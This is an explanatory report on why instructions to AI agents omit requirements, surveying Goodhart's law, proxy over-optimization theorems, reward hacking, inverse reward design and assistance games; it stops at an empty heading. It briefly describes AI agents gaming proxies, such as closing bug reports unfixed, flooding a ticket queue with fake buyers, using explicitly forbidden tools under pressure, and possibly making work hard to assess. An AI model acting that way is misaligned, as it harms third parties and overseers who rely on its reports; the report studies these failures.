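# Why instructions to AI systems miss what people want, and how repeated correction reveals it

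## What an instruction leaves out

A specification gap is the difference between what a person tells an AI system to do and what must be true for that person to consider the task done well. The gap matters most for AI agents, which are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) connected to tools such as a file editor, a browser or a payment service, so that they can act on requests as well as answer them. An agent can do everything a request says and still not do what the person wanted, and the person often notices only when they see a draft or a finished result.

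*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), which presents a benchmark for coding and research agents, illustrates the gap with an online checkout. Payments keep timing out, and the user asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The instruction is sensible, but the request logs, which the agent can open, show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost. A module that simply retries the payment charges customers twice, and the user finds out only afterwards. Given the same instruction, an agent that reads the payment records first can find that the timed-out order is already paid and complete it without a second charge.

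The user's sentence is the instruction, meaning the words that set the task and any constraints the user states at the start. The latent objective is everything that would have to be true for the user to consider the task done well, including things the user has never thought about. Here it includes at least one requirement missing from the instruction, that each order lead to exactly one charge. The first version of the module is an intermediate output, which is something the user can inspect before closing the task, such as a plan or a half-finished draft. In this case the inspection comes late, since the module is already taking customers' money. The user's later complaint is a correction, a message that redirects, rejects or adds to the work after its sender has seen some of it.

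Liu and colleagues also formalize the gap by writing what the task truly demands as a list of requirements, each a yes-or-no test on the finished work. They multiply the results, so the outcome is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails. This suits a payment system, where one broken rule can spoil everything else, much better than it suits an essay or a holiday plan. Their list is also narrower than a latent objective in general, because it includes only what any reasonable project owner would need and leaves out personal taste.

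In this scheme, an agent can learn of a missing requirement in two ways. It may deliver work that visibly breaks the requirement, after which the user understands more and writes a new instruction. Or it may find the requirement by reading files and running experiments before it delivers anything. In the payment case, the logs contained the evidence before there was any output to inspect, which counts against the idea that only intermediate outputs reveal missing requirements. But that example is constructed, and many real projects keep no such records.

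### Three sources of the gap

Requirements go missing from instructions for different reasons, and a question to the user does not work equally well for all of them.

Sometimes a person knows a requirement but doesn't state it. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, a Schneier on Security essay that proposes a measure of how far AI agents stray from what their users mean, gives the example of a friend who brings hot coffee to someone who wanted it iced. The friend could have settled this in seconds by asking, but only if they had thought to ask.

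People can't report other requirements because they haven't formed them yet. Someone asks a decorator for a warm white in the bedroom, sees the sample patches on the wall in evening light, and finds that two of them look yellow. Before seeing the patches, they couldn't have said how yellow was too yellow, or could only have guessed. People need something to look at to form a requirement like this, so asking them a question helps only if it comes with samples or options.

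An unknown requirement comes from facts that the person lacks or has wrong. For example, a tenant might ask for a shelf beside the door without knowing that an electric cable runs behind the plaster there. The tenant could answer many questions about the shelf without mentioning the cable, which a cable detector would find quickly. Liu and colleagues build this limit into their benchmark. A language model plays the user, and when the agent asks a question, it answers using only what the user understands at that point.

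The payment example complicates this a little. If the agent had asked whether a customer should ever pay twice for one order, the user would surely have said no, so in one sense the agent could have learned the requirement by asking. But the user didn't know the fact that made the question worth asking. An agent can therefore settle an unknown requirement with a question, but only after it has found the evidence and can show it to the user.

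A user's wrong beliefs cause more trouble than missing ones because they become part of the instruction. In one task from Liu and colleagues, the user proposes splitting SQL text (commands for a database) at every comma, although some of the quoted values contain commas. An agent that follows the proposal exactly will split those values too. Adding detail to the instruction would not fix this, because part of what the user said has to be removed.

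These differences limit what a study can show. In one line of earlier research, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the user knows every requirement and the agent asks questions to find the unstated ones. This tests how well a system handles requirements the user hasn't expressed, but not how well it handles requirements that nobody in the conversation knows.

### Why speakers leave things out

People routinely leave most of what they want unsaid, and careless wording explains little of this. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of why they are still understood. He proposed that people in a conversation assume they are cooperating: each says as much as the purpose of the exchange needs and no more, says what they believe, keeps to the point and speaks clearly. In one of his examples, a driver is out of petrol and a passer-by tells him there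 is a garage round the corner. The passer-by didn't say that the garage was open or had petrol to sell, but the driver infers both because the remark would otherwise be useless to him.

On this account, people are right to leave out the obvious. As Schneier on Security points out, a friend asked to fetch a coffee won't bring back raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, and nobody has to rule those things out beforehand. Adding "and please don't steal it" would make the friend wonder whether that had happened before.

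Later theorists dispute the mechanism. In *Truthfulness and Relevance*, Wilson and Sperber (2002) reject the view that a norm of literal truthfulness governs communication and argue that expectations of relevance do. The dispute matters little for instructions, because on either theory the hearer uses knowledge of the situation to work out what the words mean.

Computer scientists found the same thing when they tried to program computers to understand language. Winograd (1973), in *Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, observed that speakers depend on an intelligent hearer to fill in any necessary information. Winograd and Flores (1986), in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, went further and held that "Our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit." In their example, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. They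 look, see none, and ask where it is. The other person replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

The reply is true but useless to a thirsty person. David Chapman's *purpose of meaning*, a chapter of Meaningness, changes the situation to show how much the reply's usefulness depends on the asker's purpose. In a biochemistry laboratory, the reply would be a helpful warning to someone who wants to store a chemical that a trace of moisture would ruin. It might delight two people lost in the desert who come across a broken refrigerator with an eggplant bush growing in it. Winograd and Flores, quoted on Wikiquote's *Terry Winograd* page, state the general rule that an appropriate answer has to be relevant to the background of understanding and purpose behind the question.

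McCarthy (1986), one of the founders of AI research, rejected the conclusion they drew from this and set out to defend the formal approach against the book's attack. He admitted that some of its examples were difficult for the formal methods of the time, and said he especially liked the refrigerator question. He thought a proper treatment would need further work on non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, and perhaps a formal theory of contexts. Both sides therefore accepted that the words of the question did not supply the background, but they disagreed about whether anyone could write it down.

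Wittgenstein had already questioned whether the speaker has the missing part in mind at all. In a note in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone says "Shew the children a game", the hearer teaches the children to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects that this was not the sort of game they meant. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order. The natural answer is no, yet the objection is still fair. That is a reason to define the latent objective by what the person would accept rather than by what they were thinking when they spoke. The requirement to exclude dice is hard to classify as either unexpressed or unformed, because the speaker had not thought about dice but would have answered a question about them at once.

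A few sections later, Wittgenstein writes that if someone else drew a sharp boundary around the concept of a game, he could not acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. For tasks of this sort, the speaker has no complete instruction in mind that better wording could have conveyed.

A short instruction can still be a good one. In Wittgenstein's example, "Stand roughly here" may work perfectly. An explanation has to prevent only the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every imaginable one, and which ones would occur depends on the hearer. According to Schneier on Security, more are likely the further apart two people are in age, culture and background. Everyday cases may be easier for language models, which have absorbed much common background from text, and the essay's agent that buys a coffee plantation is an invented example.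 The agent in the payment case lacked background that was specific to one business and kept in its records.

In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) call a request underspecified when its words and the available context together don't determine what the agent should do. The same words can therefore be enough in one setting but not in another. By contrast, they treat ambiguity as a property of the language alone.

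### Omission and Goodhart's law

Suppose the user of the retry module also wants a log entry for every retry but forgets to mention it. The agent may or may not add one, and further work on the retry logic doesn't change how likely it is to do so. In a mere omission like this, the instruction leaves the unstated part to chance or to the model's habits from training, which are often good.

With double charges, by contrast, the module wrongly takes more money when it retries more persistently, even though this satisfies the instruction better. If it retries three times, and every attempt goes through but its reply is lost, the customer pays four times.

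Goodhart's law describes this pattern. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, formulated it in 1975 in a paper on British monetary policy. Past data had shown a steady relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, but the relation broke down when the authorities based policy on it. Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Later mathematical work has distinguished several variants of the law.

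A proxy is a target that someone pursues in place of the latent objective. In the checkout, the share of payments that end in a confirmation is a reasonable proxy for a working shop, as long as nobody tries to raise it by resending the same payment. Schneier on Security gives a hypothetical example with the same structure, in which a user asks an agent to buy a ticket to a popular concert through a virtual waiting room. The agent starts cloud servers that pose as millions of buyers. Each additional server improves the user's odds and crowds out more of the other people in the queue.

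The difference matters once the user starts to correct the work. One message ("please log the retries") can fix an omission without affecting anything else. With a Goodhart-style gap, a user who sees only that some payments still fail may ask for more retries, which adds to the damage. To fix this kind of gap, the user has to notice which requirement the work is meeting less well, and then name it.

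### Corrections with other causes

A correction does not by itself show that there was a specification gap. In the payment case there was one, because the user complained that "Customers are paying twice" about an instruction that never mentioned duplicate charges. But the user would send the same complaint if the instruction had said "never charge an order twice" and the agent had disregarded it. That would be a constraint violation, a breach of something the person did state. The complaint would also be the same if the agent had tried to obey but written a faulty check, which is a lack of skill.

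Researchers do not always separate specification gaps from failures to follow an instruction. She et al. count several kinds of unwanted action as misalignment. In one, the user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and the agent sends Daniel money. In another, the agent picks the right tool but fills in details that do not match the request. Both go against the user's words, so neither is a specification gap. The third example is a specification gap. The user asks the agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays overdue tickets without checking. "Handle" could mean pay, but nothing in the request or its context favors that reading, and She et al. think the agent should have presented the pending requests and asked.

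Schneier on Security makes similar distinctions. An agent that fetches second-quarter figures when the user asked for the third quarter has simply failed. The essay also mentions a test in which AI systems under pressure used tools that explicit rules had forbidden. A longer instruction would do little to prevent either failure, since the user had already stated what mattered.

Comparing the work with the instruction usually distinguishes a gap from a constraint violation, although a word like "handle" can make the distinction debatable. Lack of skill is harder to separate, because a system can also break a stated rule when it is unable to follow it. One way to separate it is to give the same system the same task with every requirement written out. Liu and colleagues ran this control, and three of the smaller models they tested still completed at most one of the 64 tasks. Many of the small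 models' failed runs ended in a loop of identical tool calls, or ran out of room for text after the agent had repeatedly read the same files. Liu and colleagues attributed those results to a floor in capability. Logs of real sessions seldom include such a control, because users rarely rerun a task with a complete instruction. A count of corrections in those logs therefore mixes all three causes.

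## Mathematical results on pursuing an incomplete objective

In the checkout example, a module that retried more persistently followed the instruction better but cost customers more money. Several researchers have built mathematical models to find out when following an instruction better leads to worse results, and whether a person who steps in along the way can prevent this. The agents in these models are much simpler than a language model, and the conclusions depend heavily on what each model assumes about the omitted part of the objective.

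### An objective that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a person who cares about L attributes of the world and would like more of each. The person can change the world only through an agent, and the objective they give it can include only J of these attributes, where J is always smaller than L. This limit reflects the difficulty of listing everything one cares about. The stated objective is therefore a proxy, and it is the agent's only connection to what the person wants.

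The attributes compete for resources because a constraint limits which states of the world are possible, and increasing any attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent may move through the possible states in any way, as long as it eventually maximizes its stated objective.

In one example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. As the system optimizes that objective, starting from a ranking with high diversity and well-being, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers include.

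Two theorems explain the drop. The first shows that if the agent settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. This may do no harm if the floors are high enough. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it does harm. For any level of utility, however low, pursuing the incomplete objective is certain to end at or below that level if some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor and if the possible states with at least a given utility always form a compact set. Loosely, compactness here means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. The guarantee fails without compactness. When both conditions hold, choosing the J attributes more cleverly or using a different optimization method doesn't help.

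Diminishing returns are the typical way to meet the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the constraint that the increase uses up. If sensitivities shrink toward zero as attributes grow, and two technical conditions hold, trades that were worthwhile early become bad later.

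A smaller example, made up for this report, illustrates this with numbers. A piece of work has three qualities, a, b and c, and its true value is √a + √b + √c. The agent has 12 units of effort to divide among them. The instruction names only a and b, and the agent starts with 3 units on each quality and 3 to spare.

| Effort on a, b, c | Step | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | Start | 5.20 |
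| 4.5, 4.5, 3 | The agent spends the spare effort on a and b | 5.97 |
| 6, 6, 0 | The agent moves all effort from c to a and b | 4.90 |
| 4, 4, 4 | The person adds c at the middle state instead | 6.00 |

The value rises while there is spare effort and falls as soon as the agent starts taking effort from c. It falls slowly at first, and the person is worse off than at the start only once the agent has cut c to about 0.1. The loss stays small because c can't go below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require an attribute that can fall very far, such as a bank balance that can go deep into debt.

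A person who inspects the work at the middle state has nothing to complain about, because a and b have improved and c hasn't changed. To make the ideal correction then, they have to notice that a little more effort would now be worth more on c than on a or b. Someone who waits for visible damage will correct later. The delay does no lasting harm in this example because effort can move back to c, but a shop that has charged its customers twice can't undo all of the damage so easily.

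### How often the person has to step in

The correction in the table names every quality, but the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can only ever give the agent an incomplete objective. At fixed intervals, the person sees the full history of the state and then keeps the objective, replaces it with another incomplete one, or switches the agent off.

If nothing restricts how the agent moves, these interventions can't guarantee any gain, because the agent could wreck an unmentioned attribute in the first interval for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. The best result the person can guarantee is zero gain, by switching the agent off immediately.

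Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, one that doesn't waste resources. It never moves to a state if it could do at least as well on the objective by changing at least one attribute less and no attribute more. Such an agent may still sacrifice an attribute the objective omits, but only to make gains in the attributes it includes.

With an efficient agent, the person can keep increasing true utility by updating the objective. Each time, they name the J attributes with the highest current sensitivity, and the new objective treats the others as fixed at their current levels. Near the current state, any increase in this objective also increases true utility. Once the agent leaves that neighborhood, the person has to choose a new list or stop the agent. Repeating this brings steady improvement until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive.

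How often the person must intervene depends on the agent's speed. If the agent changes the world at a rate of at most ε and the person intervenes every δ units of time, the world can change by at most ε times δ between interventions, and that change has to stay inside the safe neighborhood. If the agent works ten times as fast, the person therefore has to intervene ten times as often.

The person also has to observe the current level of every attribute, including those the objective omits, because those levels determine the next objective. They need to know how much a small change in each attribute would be worth to them and how much of the resource it would use. And the agent must not stop them from changing the objective.

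Because of these demands, the theorem supports repeated correction only when the person knows what they want but hasn't expressed it, and can see whether the work provides it. The theorem assumes the preference is known, but someone choosing a paint color has not yet formed one. The shopkeeper who doesn't know about duplicate charges can't see the attribute that is getting worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences and limited human rationality to later work.

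The effort example shows what can go wrong if the person stops intervening too early. Suppose at the middle state they replace the instruction with one that names only c, which is now the most sensitive quality. If the agent takes effort equally from a and b, it passes through the ideal state. But if nobody steps in again, it keeps going until all 12 units are on c, for a value of 3.46, which is worse than the 4.90 the original instruction would have produced.

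Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so any gain in the objective is also a gain in true utility. In the effort example, such an agent would stop at a value of 5.97. Combining this restriction with regular updates does better, and if each update names the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process converges to the best possible state. From the middle state, naming a and c while holding b fixed gives 3.75, 4.5 and 3.75 (value 5.99), and further rounds approach 6. But the agent would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

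### Four ways a proxy can fail

Scarce resources are only one reason a proxy diverges from a goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the holiday flat with the highest guest rating. A rating reflects the quality of the flat plus some luck, and the highest rating is probably due to both. The user should expect a flat a little worse than its rating suggests, though still better than one with a lower rating. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats it as the easiest of the four to address, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it.

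In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the proxy to values at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A user who has found ten-page briefings clearer than twenty-page ones might ask an agent to make the next briefing as short as possible, and get three lines that nobody can act on. The user may have drawn a simple rule from too narrow a range of lengths, or the relation may really change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low because the wind is stronger than it can handle. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sharp.

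Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a manager notices that healthy software projects have few open bug reports and asks an agent to reduce the number, and the agent closes the reports without fixing the bugs. Similarly, the retry module gets more confirmations by resending payments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example with language models: if informative answers also tend to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

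Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. For example, a shopper asks an agent to buy the kettle with the best reviews, but sellers who expect agents to sort by reviews have paid for fake ones. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cobra effects, in which an incentive changes how others behave. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

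The failure with the bug reports could be causal or adversarial. It is causal if the agent is simply the manager's instrument, and adversarial if the agent has an aim of its own that a low count serves. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same distinction for a teacher who alters grades. The manager would give the same correction in both cases ("fix them, don't just close them"), but an agent with its own aim might then look for another way to lower the count.

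### When rare, large errors dominate

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether the regressional case is harmless depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. The case looks harmless because the option with the highest score is still the best bet.

They write the measure as the goal plus an error, and for most of their results they assume that the error is independent of the goal. Optimization means keeping only the options with the highest measured scores, such as the top 1%. The effect of stricter selection on the goal depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. Errors many times the usual size practically never occur in a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, but they occur now and then in a power-law distribution, which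 has a thick one.

If both the goal and the error follow normal distributions, the expected goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter. The correlation between measure and goal among the selected options goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the error has a power-law tail, the expected goal rises, then drops sharply, and eventually returns to what a random choice would give.

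For example, suppose an agent searches for the flat with the lowest rent, and a few listings are missing a digit. The cheapest of twenty listings is probably a bargain, but the cheapest of twenty thousand is probably a misprint. Misprints are unrelated to what a flat is like, so the larger search probably leaves the user with a flat no better than one picked at random.

With thick-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their approximate formula puts the limit at roughly one option in 50 billion. When the goal also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. If the goal's tail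 is thicker, the measure works very well at the top.

In the independent cases, too much selection loses the earlier gains but leaves the person no worse off than a random choice would. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error's tail is thickest where the goal is worst, and there the expected value of the goal falls without limit. They then simulate a recommendation system whose measure underestimates how strongly past content shapes a user's preferences. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The algorithm that scored best on the measure achieved 986 on the goal, while another achieved 56,539. They do not present the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

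Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. For normal distributions in which the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between the goal and the measured score still fades as selection gets stronger, but the goal still rises without limit. They call this case benign. If the error has a quarter of the goal's variance and the two are uncorrelated, selecting for very high measured scores gives an expected goal of about 80% of the threshold.

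Their heavy-tailed example turns out differently. There the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is smallest, and selection drives the goal toward zero, its minimum. A thinner error tail makes it fall faster, which is the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. So the thickness of the tail is not enough to predict the damage, and one also has to know whether the large errors fall on bad options. (The two papers use the words weak and strong differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when further selection harms the goal, while Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the word for a goal that falls to its minimum.)

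### Why return rises and then falls in reinforcement learning

These selection models start with a fixed pool of options, whereas a reinforcement learning system adjusts its behavior step by step to collect more reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why pursuing a proxy reward can help at first and do harm later.

They describe each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy's expected return increases as its point moves in that direction. The true reward and the proxy are therefore two directions with some angle between them.

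If training starts inside the solid and the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving along the proxy direction also increases the true return. Eventually the point reaches a face and has to slide along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy. This new direction may lead away from the true reward, and the same risk recurs at each new face, where the path turns again. The proxy gain per unit of distance also shrinks along the way, so the path deviates more and more from the proxy direction, and the true return becomes more likely to fall the longer training continues.

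Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in different proportions. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and they conclude that the effect is common but not universal. The figure can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real tasks, where the part missing from an instruction isn't random.

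The early-stopping rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops before the first step whose proxy gain per unit of distance would be less than sin(θ) times the gain from moving straight along the proxy direction. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the gain would fall below half that rate. The rule works because every step before then is within 60 degrees of the proxy, and so within 90 degrees of every reward that could be the true one.

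In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. This happened because the rule guards against the worst of the possible true rewards, even when the actual one would have kept rising. If θ is too small, the protection can fail completely. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments of the true reward. They also did some initial work on refining the proxy during training, when the remaining uncertainty starts to affect what to do next. The stopping point would then be a good time to ask the person a question.

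### From the theorems to language models

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an attribute that the objective omits has no weight. This describes language models poorly, because training leads them to meet many requirements that a request leaves out, such as correct spelling in a letter. Some researchers go further and treat the instruction only as evidence about the objective, which leaves open how much weight the omitted requirements keep.

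In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) let the agent give some weight to qualities that the evaluation misses, and still conclude that reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting gaps in the evaluation) is structural. In their model, an agent divides a limited budget of effort among many qualities, only some of which are evaluated. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the agent's behavior is driven by the evaluation rather than by the designer's objective as the agent has absorbed it. Each unevaluated quality keeps a share 1 − λ of its true weight. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into these qualities than it should, that it puts in strictly less under mild further conditions, and that total quality falls short of the best possible.

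The proof assumes that the evaluation is incomplete and that λ is above zero. Both assumptions are plausible, but they don't determine how large the shortfall is. In the effort example, suppose the evaluation covers a and b with their correct weights. The agent then ends with a value of 5.77 out of a possible 6 at λ = 0.5, and 5.99 at λ = 0.1. It ends below the starting value of 5.20 only if the weight on c falls below about 13% of its true level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can end up worse off than before the agent began. Wang and Huang show only that the result is less than perfect, which is a much weaker claim but holds for nearly any delegate, human or artificial.

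Wang and Huang also argue that adding tools makes the problem worse without limit. They assume that a fixed share of all pairs of tools interact and that each interacting pair adds a quality to evaluate. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluation budget that grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools will then cover a share of the qualities that shrinks toward zero. But if each new tool interacts with only a few others, the number of qualities grows roughly in proportion to the number of tools, and a budget that grows at the same rate can keep up.

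The step from low coverage to severe distortion also has a gap. Wang and Huang cite their first proposition for it, but that proposition compares the agent only with the ideal and does not show that the loss grows as coverage shrinks. In the extreme case where the evaluation covers nothing, their own equation gives every quality the same share of its true weight, so the agent would divide its effort perfectly. The paper reports no experiments, but it makes a testable prediction that the same model with more tools should do worse on qualities that nobody evaluates.

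Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the results on error tails to reach a stronger conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, and that no formal objective fully captures what the developers intended, so some discrepancy is inevitable. Since nobody can measure the tail of that discrepancy or find the breaking point in advance, they treat harmful over-optimization as a "plausible default" and call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose systems.

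It's hard to dispute that some discrepancy exists, but the conclusion depends on its tail being at least as thick as the goal's. Maier and colleagues support this only with the informal argument that the error can grow along the many dimensions the objective leaves open. Many dimensions don't by themselves produce a thick tail, since the sum of many small independent errors tends toward a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a better reason to worry, that a deployed system can change its environment and create feedback loops, but they call that discussion speculative. Maier and colleagues are also writing about the objective that shapes a system over a whole training run. An agent that writes one draft and stops puts far less optimization pressure on the user's instruction than one that keeps revising until an automatic check gives the highest possible score.

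Wang and Huang also conjecture that more capable agents may produce work that is harder to assess, either because it is more complex or because the agent gains from making it hard to assess. The person would then no longer be able to see the omitted attributes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of steady gains from repeated correction would no longer apply.

The assumption of scarcity also fits some tasks better than others. The qualities of a holiday compete for the same money and days, and those of a short briefing compete for space, so the rise and fall in the effort example describes both reasonably well. But in the checkout task, a few extra lines of code let the module recover from timeouts without charging anyone twice. Once the user points out the duplicate charges, the agent can meet the new requirement without giving up the old one.

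## Models that treat an instruction as evidence of what is wanted

An agent that simply maximizes its stated objective treats the instruction as a complete account of what the person wants. It could instead treat the instruction as evidence. Such an agent considers several hypotheses about the latent objective, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities whenever the person says or does something informative. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

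P(objective | message) ∝ P(message | objective) × P(objective)

The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that objective would send that message in that setting. The last term is the prior, the probability of the objective before the message arrived. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The agent multiplies the two terms for each possible objective, then scales the results so that they sum to 1.

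In the checkout task, suppose the agent considers two hypotheses: the shopkeeper wants as many confirmed payments as possible, even if some customers pay twice, or the shopkeeper wants exactly one charge per order. A shopkeeper who thinks timed-out payments have failed would ask for a retry module either way, so the request leaves the probabilities unchanged. The agent's prior already favors one charge per order because it reflects some knowledge of shops. A later complaint about double payments would remove most of the remaining doubt, but the agent would still need the evidence in the payment logs to write the right module.

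### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to the reward functions that engineers write for robots. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the robot only on maps with those kinds of terrain and never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the function literally, it may drive straight through.

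Their key assumption is that designers tend to choose a proxy that works well in the environment they have in mind. To state it formally, they describe a route by its features φ, such as how much grass it crosses, and score it with a list of weights w, one per feature. If w* stands for the weights Alice truly wants and w̃ for the ones she writes down, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count the robot would produce in Alice's environment by following w̃, so w*·φ̃ is the true value of that behavior. The number β measures how good a designer the robot takes her to be. At β = 0 she picks weights at random, and at a high β she almost always picks ones that work well. Bayes' rule then turns the formula around:

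P(w* | w̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*) × P(w*)

The term Z(w*) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. Without it, the robot would favor any w* that rates all behavior highly, even if it didn't help explain why Alice chose the proxy she did.

In the formula, the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z, because Alice's environment has no lava and the lava count is zero whichever proxy she writes. If the robot's prior for lava is independent of its prior for other terrain, its beliefs about lava don't change, so it doesn't take her reward function as evidence that lava is harmless.

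The robot also has to account for this uncertainty when it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of possible weights and had the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Maximizing the average reward over all hypotheses would have ignored the uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with the average weights. In small grid worlds, this robot avoided lava far more reliably than a literal one, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. It did worse when Alice's reward function relied on a classifier that sorted each square into one of the known terrain types. The intended behavior then depended on the classifier's labels, so it was harder for the robot to infer a reward function that explained that behavior from raw readings.

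This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would have been good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be an important part of the solution.

The same reasoning works for the retry module. The shopkeeper was thinking of payments that had really failed, and a careless module and a careful one handle those identically. The request therefore isn't evidence that careless behavior is acceptable when a payment has gone through. But *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that inverse reward design requires knowing the proxy, the alternatives the designer could have chosen, how the robot would behave under the proxy, and the environment the designer had in mind. A one-line request to a language model rarely lists the situations its author considered, so the agent has to guess them.

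### Assistance games

Inverse reward design interprets one statement, but a person who delegates a task can also teach the agent, answer its questions and correct it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this exchange as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning inferred a person's objective by watching them act. That approach assumes the robot only watches and the human acts as an expert who ignores the robot's need to learn, according to *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it, because the learner never sees where the spare beans are.

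The game begins with a random draw of the state of the world and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players know the probabilities behind the draw, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both observe the state and choose an action, and each sees what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot therefore gains by learning θ, and the human gains by teaching θ to the robot, although the game rewards neither directly.

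Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. Once the robot has used a correction to update its belief, it can discard the wording.

They also showed that a helpful human should sometimes act against their immediate preference. In their example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

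If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. If the human makes two staples, worth 1.02, a robot that expects expert behavior infers a clear preference and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the human 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 later. It is the better choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly one half.

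Users of real systems may do something similar. Someone who wants a slightly shorter draft might write "far too long" because milder comments had little effect. An agent that takes the comment literally will cut too much.

### Intent as a hidden state

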